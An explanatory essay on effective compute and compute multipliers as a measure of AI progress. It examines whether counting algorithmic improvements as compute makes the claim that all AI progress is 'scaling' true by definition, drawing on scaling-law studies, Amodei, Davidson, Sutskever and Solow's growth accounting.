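# Effective compute: does counting ideas as compute make all AI progress "scaling"?

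## What is effective compute, and how is a compute multiplier worked out?

Effective compute is a unit for measuring progress in artificial intelligence that expresses improvements in method as amounts of computing power. If a new way of training a model gets the same result as the old way with a quarter of the computation, then each unit of computation done the new way counts as four. That factor of four is the compute multiplier, sometimes called the "compute-equivalent gain" or "efficiency gain". Effective compute is the amount of computation actually performed times the multiplier.

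The models discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called parameters. Training gradually adjusts the parameters using examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, each of which is called a FLOP. For language models, a rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, reports that the model uses 35 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens in the main phase. By that rule, the main phase took about 6.3e24 (6.3 × 10²⁴) FLOP. Everything else about training is called the recipe: the architecture (how the parameters connect), the optimizer (the rule that adjusts them), the data and the procedure.

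Researchers judge the result of training mainly by loss and benchmark scores. Loss is prediction error. A language model's loss is low when it assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Some loss, called the irreducible loss, always remains because nobody could predict the next word of a text every time. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about, but they change much less regularly than loss.

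To find a recipe's scaling curve, researchers train it with several different amounts of compute, plot the best result at each amount, and draw a line through the points. For language models, the reducible part of the loss falls as a power of compute. This power is called the scaling exponent, and a larger exponent means a steeper curve.

Some people think recent progress in AI is essentially scaling, meaning that developers used existing methods to train models with vastly more compute. Others think much of the progress came from new ideas, and that the old methods would never have reached today's results with more compute alone.

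### Where the convention came from

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) holds performance fixed and measures how much less compute later models need to reach it. The baseline is AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time, a measure called "top-5" accuracy. Hernandez and Brown trained later architectures from scratch and calculated the compute each needed to match that accuracy by multiplying FLOP per image, images per epoch (one pass through the data) and the number of epochs. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half the FLOP per epoch, so 44 times less compute. This means the compute required halved every 16 months. Over the same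 period, Moore's law, the long-run trend in the price of hardware, would have made the same training 11 times cheaper.

They also defined effective compute, in terms that later writers have mostly kept. It is the compute needed to scale up the models of 2012 until they match those of 2018, using more parameters, more data and "some tuning, but nothing more clever than that". The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over those years, and efficiency had improved 25-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold (300,000 × 25). *AI and efficiency*, the OpenAI post that accompanied the paper, compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a FLOP achieved more in 2019 than in 2012.

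Hernandez and Brown rightly called the 7.5 million figure more speculative than the rest of their work, because the factor of 25 came from one modest level of accuracy at one task and they applied it to the largest training runs of 2018, which included systems for playing Go and Dota. They thought 25 was more likely too low than too high. In machine translation, the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, had matched an older system with 61 times less compute after only three years. Their method also measures savings only after a system first reaches the target, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet saved over earlier methods.

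Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied the same idea with a different method, fitting a statistical model to a large set of published image classifiers. They estimated that better algorithms double effective compute every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended this approach to language models. In their model, a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying both the number of parameters and the amount of data. They combine these two "effective" quantities into effective compute using the six-operations rule.

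The best-known statement of the convention is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released models close to the American frontier at a much lower reported cost, and Amodei argued that this was roughly in line with the normal trend. In his example, a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. An innovation with a compute multiplier of 2 "shifts the curve", so that 40% now costs $5 million and 60% costs $50 million. Amodei says every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, many of about 1.2, some of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. He cites the 2020 result as 1.68 times a year, which is equivalent to the 16-month doubling, and guesses that the rate had since risen to about 4 times a year.

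Amodei's essay uses money as its unit, so its category is wider than the one in the academic papers. New chips shift his curve, and so does running a model more efficiently on the same chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, suggests that the figure of 4 may be partly due to double counting. Suppose a company enlarges its cluster, the share of the chips' capacity in use falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. They have found a multiplier of 1.5. If the enlarged cluster, at 60% use, is also counted as growth in compute, the same gain is counted twice.

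By 2026 the multiplier was an ordinary research metric. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses it to compare optimizers, and *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) uses it to compare training datasets. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) used it to measure a much smaller change. They let a language model learn 32 values that govern how it keeps track of word order, which are usually set by hand. The multiplier was 1.034 for a model with 2.5 billion parameters.

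### The procedure

The steps are the same whether the change is tiny or large.

1. Choose a reference recipe, usually the method in use before the change.
2. Choose a measure, such as loss on a fixed body of text or the score on a benchmark, and a level of performance that both recipes can reach.
3. Train each recipe with several amounts of compute and draw the two scaling curves.
4. Read off the compute that each curve needs for the chosen level, and divide the reference recipe's figure by the new recipe's.

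If the old recipe needs 1e23 FLOP to reach the chosen loss and the new one needs 2.5e22, the multiplier is 4. A run of the new recipe with 1e23 FLOP of physical compute then counts as 4e23 FLOP of effective compute, the estimated amount the old recipe would need to match it. This estimate assumes that the multiplier is still 4 at the larger scale, since the multiplier was calculated with the new recipe at 2.5e22 FLOP and this run uses four times as much.

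In day-to-day work, developers estimate multipliers without fitting a separate curve for each candidate change. Microsoft AI trains its reference recipe at a "ladder" of increasing model sizes and fits a curve to the losses. If a candidate run reaches loss L' with compute C', the curve gives the compute the reference would need to reach L', and dividing that by C' gives the multiplier. Microsoft repeats this at several budgets before adopting a change, since the benefit of a new idea often shrinks as compute grows.

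Karypis and colleagues drew straight lines between their measured runs, which were a factor of ten or more apart in compute, instead of using a fitted formula. A scaling curve bends below a straight line drawn between any two of its points, so this method makes the reference look worse than it is and inflates the multiplier. To reduce this error, which matters for a multiplier as small as 1.034, they plotted against the logarithm of compute, where the curve bends less.

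### When the multiplier is a constant

There is one case in which the step from 2.5e22 to 1e23 is safe, and a few lines of algebra give it. Suppose the reference recipe follows the curve

loss = E + K·C^(-a)

where C is training compute, E is the irreducible loss, a is the scaling exponent, and K sets the size of the part that compute can remove. Now suppose an improvement lowers K to K' and leaves E and a alone. Let the reference need compute C to reach some loss, and let the new recipe need C' to reach the same one. E is common to both sides and cancels:

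K·C^(-a) = K'·C'^(-a)

C / C' = (K / K')^(1/a)

The left side of the last line is the compute multiplier. The right side doesn't depend on loss or compute, so the multiplier is the same at every level of either. On a chart with compute on a logarithmic axis, the new curve is the old one shifted to the left. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses this picture to introduce software progress, and warns that the picture assumes the two curves are parallel.

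*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) derives the same result for a new language-model architecture compared with a standard one, and explicitly treats the shared exponent as a hypothesis. It also notes that as compute grows, the multiplier stays constant while the difference in loss goes to zero. With a = 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks that difference by about a fifth.

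The exponent 1/a makes multipliers large. If an improvement cuts the reducible loss by 10%, K/K' is 1/0.9. The multiplier is that ratio to the power 1/a, which is about 2.9 when a is 0.1 and about 8.2 when a is 0.05. Published values of a fall within this range or somewhat above it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 for small modern Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Transformers displaced. They also cite 0.154 from an influential 2022 scaling study that used different text and split it into tokens differently.

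| Scaling exponent a | Where it comes from | Cut in reducible loss from doubling compute | Multiplier for a 10% cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.154 | the 2022 scaling study | 10.1% | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | round number | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 0.093 | Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2% | 3.1 |
| 0.067 | LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues | 4.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.05 | round number | 3.4% | 8.2 |

The same reduction in loss gives a larger multiplier when the reference curve is flatter, because matching that reduction with compute alone would take more compute. A high multiplier can therefore mean that the idea was good or that adding compute does little to lower the loss, and you can't tell which from the multiplier alone.

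AlexNet shows a small version of the effect, although on the learning curve of a single run rather than on a scaling curve. It reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training epochs, and the last 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the headline figure would have been 30 instead of 44 if AlexNet's makers had stopped at 62 epochs.

Small errors in measuring loss are magnified in the same way. Karypis and colleagues found that the old and new recipes differed in loss by 0.0066 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) in one of their smaller models, which had 217 million parameters. Total loss at that size was about 2.9 nats. If roughly 1 nat of that is reducible and a is about 0.1, the gap is two thirds of one percent of the reducible loss, equivalent to about 7% of compute. They repeated the comparison with three random seeds, and the gap was 3 to 7 times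 the variation between seeds, so the gain looks real. In a less careful experiment, a measured multiplier of 1.05 could easily be mostly luck.

The multiplier also depends on E, which nobody observes directly. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 for their dataset and list estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 in other work on similar web text. If the loss drops from 2.9 to 2.8 and a = 0.1, an E of 1.9 means that the reducible loss has fallen by 10% and the multiplier is 2.9. With an E of 1.7, the reducible loss has fallen by about 8% and the multiplier is 2.4. This example slightly overstates the problem, because in practice a different E goes with a different fitted exponent. Gundlach and colleagues found that their overall totals changed fairly little across a reasonable range of E.

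### The choices behind a single number

A multiplier is usually reported as a number on its own, but it depends on at least four decisions. Changing any of them can change the number, sometimes by a lot.

A compute multiplier depends partly on how well the reference recipe has been tuned. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each adjustment to the parameters is) for every model except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold while hardly affecting the models' final accuracy. The change was reasonable, since the other models' designers had not been aiming for AlexNet's accuracy, but a factor of two to four is large relative to the overall 44-fold gain.

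The reference also moves, because each change Microsoft AI accepts becomes part of the next reference ladder. Successive multipliers therefore have different denominators, but they can be multiplied together as long as each compares a recipe with its immediate predecessor at the same loss, because the intermediate compute figures then cancel. Testing each component separately and multiplying the results can misstate the combined gain. For the changes that lead from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues got 21.7 this way, but only 7.9 when they compared the two complete recipes directly at the same loss.

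The multiplier depends on the measure used for each axis of the chart. Microsoft's model is a "mixture of experts", in which only a few blocks of parameters act on any given token. The company chose a layout that alternates these blocks with ordinary layers over one that has them in every layer. When it counted cost in FLOP, the rejected layout had an average multiplier of 1.03 over the chosen one across its tests, a 3% gain. The figure was 1.06 on mathematics alone and 0.99 on general knowledge. When Microsoft instead counted training time on its own hardware, the average was 0.82, an 18% loss. It generally prefers FLOP, arguing that established architectures have had years of engineering to make them run fast and a new one should not have to compete with that.

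Even the average depends on the chosen weights. Microsoft gives coding half of the total weight and multilingual text a twentieth. Multipliers vary more when measured on benchmarks than on losses. The method in *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* has average multipliers between 1.27 and 2.42, depending on which other data selection method it is compared with, and as much as 3.7 over random selection on a single benchmark.

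The level of performance has to be one that both recipes reach. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares two designs for models that handle images as well as text, includes this condition in its definition. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the choice of level within that range can still greatly affect the result. If the target is easy, early models need only a little more compute to reach it, and better algorithms seem to contribute little, but if it is hard, early models might need almost any amount, and algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress. They calculate that the pace of progress in Hernandez and Brown's data could vary by about a factor of ten between an easy threshold and a difficult one. Hernandez and Brown had worried about this too, so they also measured progress at a higher accuracy, that of the 2015 network ResNet-50. The compute needed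 to reach it halved every 17 months, compared with 16 months for AlexNet's level, which is some reassurance, though it comes from only one extra point.

The last and least visible of the four questions is whose compute to hold fixed. One can start with a run of the old recipe and find how little compute the new recipe needs to match it, or start with a run of the new recipe and find how much the old one needs. The two methods give the same multiplier if the curves are parallel, but not if the exponents differ, because the multiplier then changes with scale. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the multiplier between an LSTM and a Transformer at 1e17 FLOP depends on which model is trained with that much compute. A Transformer needs about 7e15 FLOP to match an LSTM trained with 1e17, a multiplier of roughly 14. An LSTM needs about 3.7e18 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with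 1e17, a multiplier of roughly 37.

The 14 and the 37 also differ in how much of each comparison has been observed. The 14 compares runs at or near sizes that the experimenters trained. The 37 requires an LSTM run dozens of times larger than any in the study, and Epoch AI notes that the study's LSTM experiments stayed under 1e17 FLOP. Hernandez and Brown's 44 can be observed, like the 14, because it measures how much less compute a newer method needs to reach an old result. The effective compute of a current frontier model is an extrapolation, like the 37, because it estimates how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new result, and nobody has trained the old recipe at that size.

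## Does the definition make "progress is scaling" true?

If the old recipe's scaling curve keeps rising far enough, some amount of compute would make the old recipe match the new one. This follows from the shape of the curve, without training the old recipe at frontier size. So if "progress is scaling" means only that every improvement in AI equals some amount of extra compute, the definition of effective compute nearly makes it true, and hardly any experiment could count against it. But people who use the phrase usually make stronger claims, which could be false.

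### Why some amount of compute always matches

Suppose the reference recipe scores 40% on a benchmark with 1e22 FLOP and 80% with 1e26, and its score rises continuously in between. A new recipe scores 65% with 1e23. The reference recipe must also score 65% at some amount of compute between 1e22 and 1e26, because a continuous score passes through every value between 40% and 80% (the intermediate value theorem). If that amount is 1e25, the new recipe's multiplier is 100.

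The argument doesn't depend on how the new recipe got to 65%. The multiplier is 100 whether its designers found a better optimizer or let the test answers leak into the training text, even though in the second case the model has learned little except the answers.

A multiplier can be calculated even for human learning, though the human brain did not come from scaling up a language model. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, calculated one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 1e24 FLOP, and assumes that training an AI system able to take over all of an AI company's research would take 1e28. These figures come from what the post labels a toy calculation, and they give human learning a multiplier of 10,000 over the AI system's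 training.

The theorem has two conditions. Continuity is a minor restriction, because scores that vary from run to run become smooth enough when researchers average several runs. The more important condition is that the old method must be able to match the new result with enough compute. If its curve levels off at 60%, no amount of compute will get the old method to 65%.

Davidson's post allowed for a new paradigm that would bring massive progress while effective compute hardly grew. A reader objected that if capabilities have gone up, effective compute has gone up "by definition". The reader suggested that Davidson might have meant that the old paradigm would need an infinite amount of compute.

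Davidson replied with a finite case, a paradigm in which each doubling of compute helps as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Measured against the old paradigm, effective compute might grow by more than ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but measured against the new one, it might grow by only a couple. A thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, so a factor of 10 in the new unit equals a factor of about 10^10 in the old one.

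Both are right because they use different reference recipes. The statement "effective compute grew tenfold" is incomplete without a reference recipe.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Progress is scaling" can mean three different things. The accounting claim is that one can write any improvement as some amount of extra compute. The sufficiency claim is that the old recipe would actually have reached the same result with that extra compute. The causal claim is that progress happened because compute grew, and would have been small otherwise. Because the same phrase covers all three, someone who proves the accounting claim can easily believe they have proved the others.

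The accounting can work even when the sufficiency claim fails. Suppose researchers train an old recipe with 1e20, 1e21 and 1e22 FLOP, fit a curve, and find that it reaches the new model's loss at 1e25. They record 1e25 as the new model's effective compute. If the old recipe would have become unstable at 1e24, or run out of useful text, it would never have reached that loss, but the recorded figure would be the same. The theorem requires a curve that reaches the new result, and a fitted formula will reach any loss above the irreducible one, even though a real training run might not.

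Forecasters rely quite heavily on the sufficiency claim. In a discussion with Davidson on the forum LessWrong, Trent Kannegieter pointed out that an earlier Davidson report starts from a model in which the algorithms of about 2020 could reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work people can) if they had enough compute. Kannegieter responded that anyone who doubts that scaling existing language models would achieve this should expect to need more than additional compute. The two could still disagree about this even if they agreed on every published compute multiplier.

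The sufficiency claim can also be true while the causal claim is false. Suppose a treaty freezes the largest training runs at 1e25 FLOP for five years, while better methods make training 100 times more efficient, so effective compute rises to 1e27 FLOP. Suppose also that the old recipe would have matched the final model if given 1e27 FLOP. Compute still can't have caused the progress, because the largest runs used no more of it at the end than at the start.

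*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates a future much like this. It holds compute constant after AI takes over AI research, and estimates a chance of about 60% that software improvements alone would then produce more than three years of progress in less than one. The post equates three years of progress with a 1000-fold increase in effective compute. In that future, effective compute would grow 1000-fold without any new chips, and calling that scaling would be odd.

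Growth in compute can also cause progress that training the old recipe for longer could not have produced. AI companies use a lot of compute for experiments, so a company with ten times as many chips could test ten times as many designs and find one that its old recipe couldn't match at any size. This possibility makes the causal claim hard to test. In a comment, Sharmake Farah quotes Davidson as saying that it's hard to separate the compute used for experiments from the compute used for training and running models, and very hard to divide the credit between compute and researchers when both are increasing together.

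### Compute is one unit among several

Davidson's post also shows how freely one can change the unit. It treats a year of progress at recent rates as a tenfold increase in effective compute, so six years is a millionfold increase. Elsewhere it uses numbers of AI workers as the unit, so software "doubles" when an improvement speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. It then cites a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might mean 1000 times more copies that each think four times faster and are significantly more capable.

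If measuring progress in compute showed that compute caused it, measuring progress in years would show that the calendar caused it.

Somebody who cared mainly about text could just as well describe the whole history of language models as growth in "effective data". DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that, as compute grows, it's best to increase parameters and training data in equal proportion. Since compute is proportional to the two multiplied together, 100 times more compute means ten times more parameters and ten times more text. An idea with a compute multiplier of 100 is therefore worth as much as training a model ten times larger on ten times more text.

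We could also convert compute into ideas. Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, ten times as much compute is equivalent to about 2.1 years of better algorithms. So we could define a unit called "effective ideas" and say that a company that buys ten times as many chips has gained about 2.1 years of ideas. All progress would then count as ideas by definition, including the part that came from buying chips.

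"Effective ideas" has the same kind of weakness as effective compute. Effective compute fails when the old recipe's curve levels off, and effective ideas would fail when there are too few undiscovered improvements left to match the extra chips. Davidson's post assumes there is such a limit, on the grounds that no software will ever make a basic calculator perform as well as a top human expert.

The effective compute unit doesn't determine how much AI progress is due to compute and how much to software, so that split has to be set separately. Davidson's simulations assume half each, and users of the online version can change the split.

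A flat reference curve inflates the multiplier, so a large multiplier doesn't show that scaling works well. In an extreme case that Ord gives, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times more compute on the scaling law OpenAI published in 2020. An idea that halved the loss would therefore have a multiplier of about a million.

Ord accordingly describes the scaling laws as proof of "poor but predictable scaling". He doesn't think the companies were foolish to rely on it, since in his view they saw that they had room to spend much more and that the value of better AI might grow much faster than its accuracy. But if the multipliers from a decade of research combine to a millionfold gain, chips alone would have been a terrible way to achieve it, whether or not they would have worked eventually.

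### The economists' version

Economists have long used a unit with the same form. In the standard growth model, which goes back to Robert Solow, a country's output Y depends on its capital K (machines, buildings and so on), its labour L (hours of work) and its technology A. Textbooks often write it like this:

Y = K^a · (A·L)^(1-a)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1, often about a third. The product A·L is called "effective labour". If A doubles, every worker counts as two, just as a compute multiplier of 2 makes every FLOP count as two. But nobody concludes from this formula that economic growth is just more labour.

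Solow's own results suggest the opposite. In "Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function" (1957), he studied the American economy from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour of work roughly doubled. He attributed about one eighth of the increase to more capital per worker and the other seven eighths to technical change, by which he meant anything that let the same labour and capital produce more.

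In those papers Solow didn't attach technology to labour at all. He had it multiply the whole formula, which economists call neutral progress. For the formula above, the two versions are the same, as a line of algebra shows:

K^a · (A·L)^(1-a) = A^(1-a) · K^a · L^(1-a)

One can also move the technology term onto capital:

K^a · (A·L)^(1-a) = (A^((1-a)/a) · K)^a · L^(1-a)

If a is one third, an invention that doubles A has the same effect as doubling the number of workers, quadrupling the capital, or getting 59% more output from the existing workers and machines. Data on output, labour and capital can't show which of these descriptions is correct, because all three predict the same output in every case.

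A compute multiplier has the same ambiguity when the scaling curves are parallel. If the scaling exponent is 0.1, a recipe with a multiplier of 4 performs as well as the baseline recipe would with four times the compute. It also leaves 13% less reducible loss than the baseline at the same compute. Both descriptions fit the same curve, so saying that an idea was like more compute is equivalent to saying that it made compute work better.

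Economists can use evidence to distinguish their versions of progress only if the formula is wrong. Under most other formulas, labour-augmenting progress changes the balance between wages and profits differently from neutral progress, and economists could look for that difference. Similarly, if a new AI recipe's curve is steeper than the old one's, no single multiplier fits at every scale. How the multiplier changes with scale is then a fact about the recipes that can't be derived from the definition.

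Solow's work also shows when the conversion fails. In his Nobel lecture, Solow recalled that the growth theory he inherited treated the ratio of capital to output as a technological constant. In an extreme version of that assumption, each machine needs exactly one operator and every machine already has one. Extra workers would produce nothing, so no number of them could match an invention that doubled each machine's output. "Effective labour" has a value for every invention only because Solow dropped fixed proportions and let labour substitute for capital. Effective compute likewise requires compute to substitute for ideas, and whether it does is an empirical question about each recipe.

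### Which scaling hypotheses could fail?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis that ability grows with compute. The weak version is that a model's error on fresh data falls as a power law of training compute. This could easily turn out false, since error might stop falling, as some sceptics expect. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the weak version uninteresting on its own, because nobody would care about this error if it were unrelated to what models can do.

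The strong version is that new abilities emerge as the error falls. Researchers often define an emergent ability as one that appears suddenly and unpredictably. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that this makes the hypothesis untestable, because no result could contradict a prediction of unspecified surprises. They also cite work from 2023 in which sudden jumps in the arithmetic of GPT models disappeared when answers were scored by the number of wrong symbols instead of as right or wrong. The scoring method also affects multipliers, because right-or-wrong scores tend to be flat before a jump, and where the curve is flat, a tiny gain in score translates into a huge amount of compute.

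The weak version is more or less what the accounting claim needs, a reference curve that keeps improving smoothly. So good scaling laws support using effective compute as a unit. They don't support the idea that compute is what matters, because each law describes one recipe, and even perfect laws for every recipe wouldn't explain why some curves are so much lower than others.

The objection to the strong version, as defined, seems right. But an advocate of scaling could drop the part about unpredictability and predict when particular abilities will arrive. Dario Amodei has done roughly that.

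### Amodei's seven ingredients

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Amodei what exactly the industry was scaling these days. Amodei answered that his hypothesis hadn't changed since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever techniques don't matter very much and that only a few things do. He thought he had listed seven:

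1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. the length of training
5. an objective function (the quantity that training tries to improve) that can keep scaling
6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable so that compute "flows" without running into trouble

Amodei said he had seen very little since then that was inconsistent with this. He said models now improve with more reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and earn rewards for success, in the same way that they improve with more initial training on text.

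This is a much broader view than "progress is scaling compute". Compute, data quantity and training time are amounts, but the other ingredients on Amodei's list are qualities, which people improve by having ideas. Breadth of data is one example. Amodei told Patel that when OpenAI trained its first GPT model on a narrow collection of fiction, getting better at one kind of text didn't carry over well to others. Generalization came when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad collection of web pages, gathered by following links from Reddit. Amodei can explain this because his list includes breadth of data, but someone who thought that only compute mattered would have trouble explaining it.

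The breadth of the list makes the hypothesis more plausible but also harder to contradict. Better filtering of training text counts as data quality, and training on mathematics problems with checkable answers counts as a scalable objective. Many of the changes in architecture since AlexNet count as conditioning because they helped signals pass through deep networks without exploding or dying out. If every idea that works can be assigned to one of the seven categories afterwards, the list also makes the hypothesis true by definition.

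A fairer test would match two training runs on all seven ingredients and vary something else. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs with Transformers comes fairly close. It gave the Transformer a multiplier of about 14 or 37, depending on which model's compute is held fixed. With compute growing fourfold a year, that is roughly two to two and a half years of growth. It's unclear whether this is a counterexample, because "doesn't matter very much" has no number attached. A factor of 37 is small compared with the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, but very large for a company that hopes to stay six months ahead of its competitors. A determined defender could also still say that the LSTM's real problem was poor conditioning.

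Other results would be harder to explain away. All seven ingredients could increase while models stopped improving, or someone could find a learning method that needs vastly less data. Amodei concedes that it is a real puzzle why models train on trillions of words when no person ever encounters that many, but he guesses that it doesn't matter. Suppose a new algorithm learned from a child's lifetime of language and, with no other advantage, outperformed models trained on the whole internet. Cleverness would have mattered a great deal, but under the effective compute definition the improvement would still count as a huge gain from scaling.

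If Amodei's forecasts fail, that would also count against the hypothesis. He told Patel he was about 90% confident of getting what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main technical doubt was about tasks where success is hard to verify, such as writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. If models mastered mathematics and programming but were still poor at such tasks after a decade, the seven ingredients wouldn't be enough. But if the forecast comes true, that won't show that compute was responsible, because thousands of researchers will have been coming up with ideas during the same ten years.

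### Sutton and Sutskever

Patel raised an objection with Amodei that he tentatively attributed to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The attribution is a little surprising because Sutton wrote the best-known essay in favour of compute, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Rushing and Gomez-Lavin summarize the essay as arguing that, over seventy years of research on problems such as chess, Go, speech and vision, general methods of search and learning, which can use more and more compute, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task.

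As Patel paraphrases the objection, a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and compute, plus custom-built practice environments, to learn to use Excel or a web browser. The need for all this suggests that the industry lacks the right learning algorithm and is scaling the wrong thing. This objection is compatible with the essay, because one can believe both that methods which exploit compute will win and that today's language models are the wrong method.

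Amodei replied that the practice environments are meant to produce generalization, as broad web text did for GPT-2, rather than to cover every skill. He also suggested that training a model falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because a model starts from random numbers while a baby's brain already has a lot of structure. This comparison reasonably explains why a model needs so much initial training. It is a weaker answer to Patel's follow-up question about why companies build environments to teach particular software products if trained models can already learn on the fly. Amodei said he couldn't speak for other companies.

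At least as Patel tells it, Sutton disputes the sufficiency claim rather than the multipliers. In this account, he objects that more of the present recipe won't produce a learner like a human being.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and later became chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He expected another age of research from 2026. He also predicted that scaling models up another 100 times would make a difference but wouldn't transform what they can do.

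His periods fit badly with the effective-compute estimates. On Hernandez and Brown's figures for 2012 to 2018, during the age of research, physical compute accounted for about 80% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. At the more recent rates that Ord cites, fourfold for compute and threefold for algorithms, the physical share is about 56%. By this measure, scaling contributed a larger share of growth in the age of research than in the age of scaling. Hernandez and Brown's 25-fold efficiency gain is a rough figure, but the true gain would have to be far larger to reverse the order.

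Sutskever was presumably describing how researchers spent their effort. Before 2020 they were looking for a recipe that would work better at larger scale, and afterwards they had one. That is a sensible way to divide the period, but the share of growth that came from chips doesn't capture it, because compute can grow enormously in a decade when progress still comes from people working out how to use it.

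### What the world could still contradict

The most direct testable claim is that the old recipe, given enough compute, would have matched the newer model's performance. Testing this for a frontier model with a multiplier of 1000 over the reference would take as much compute as 1000 frontier training runs.

Whether one multiplier can describe an idea at every scale, on every measure and in combination with other ideas is also an empirical question. Ord's essay for Forethought treats the multipliers as constant across scales. In his account, a year of better algorithms lowers the constant in front, but improving quality still takes exponentially more compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes a similar assumption for its forecasts, but lists among its limitations that researchers might find architectures with more favourable scaling. If they have already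 done so, the total from adding up past multipliers depends on the scale at which they are measured.

The causal claim needs the most evidence. Judging it requires knowing how much models would have improved if companies had kept the computers they had in 2012, and how many later ideas researchers would have missed without bigger clusters to test them on. Neither figure can be derived from an accounting convention. A chip shortage that affected only half the world's laboratories would be a good experiment if the two groups didn't share their research.

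## What can records of past models tell us about ideas and compute?

No one has run an experiment that restricts compute at some laboratories and not others, so researchers have mostly estimated the contribution of ideas from the release dates, training compute and scores of published models. They estimate how much of the improvement the extra compute would have produced by itself, and credit the rest to better methods. Any error in the estimate for compute therefore causes an error in the estimate for ideas.

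### Halving every eight months

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 400 language models and could use 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. For each one they had the publication date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the loss on one of three standard bodies of text. They started from the formula in the Chinchilla paper:

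loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the error that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the error that comes from having limited data. To bring in ideas, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow at a steady rate:

effective N = N·e^(g·t)

effective D = D·e^(h·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. Because compute is proportional to N times D, better methods make effective compute grow at the rate g + h.

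They tried about 90 versions of this model and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year and attributes it to a 2024 study.

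In the fit, better methods shrink the data term of the loss by an estimated rate of about 3.5% a year, and β is estimated at 0.040. Dividing the first figure by the second gives h, which is about 0.9. With β this small, doubling the data shrinks the same term by only 2.7%, so a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying the data by about 2.5. The corresponding rate for parameters, g, is only about 0.06. Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When one estimate goes up the other goes down, so the fit determines their sum much more precisely than either rate.

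Ho and colleagues extended the trend over 2014 to 2023 and got a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so by this estimate effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold, and physical compute accounted for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. They rightly call the extrapolation naive. No two models in their data differ in efficiency by even 10,000 times. The estimated gain is 2.7 times a year, so moving the start date by one year changes the total almost threefold. In later experiments, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain to a few changes that help more as compute grows, which a steady yearly rate can't represent.

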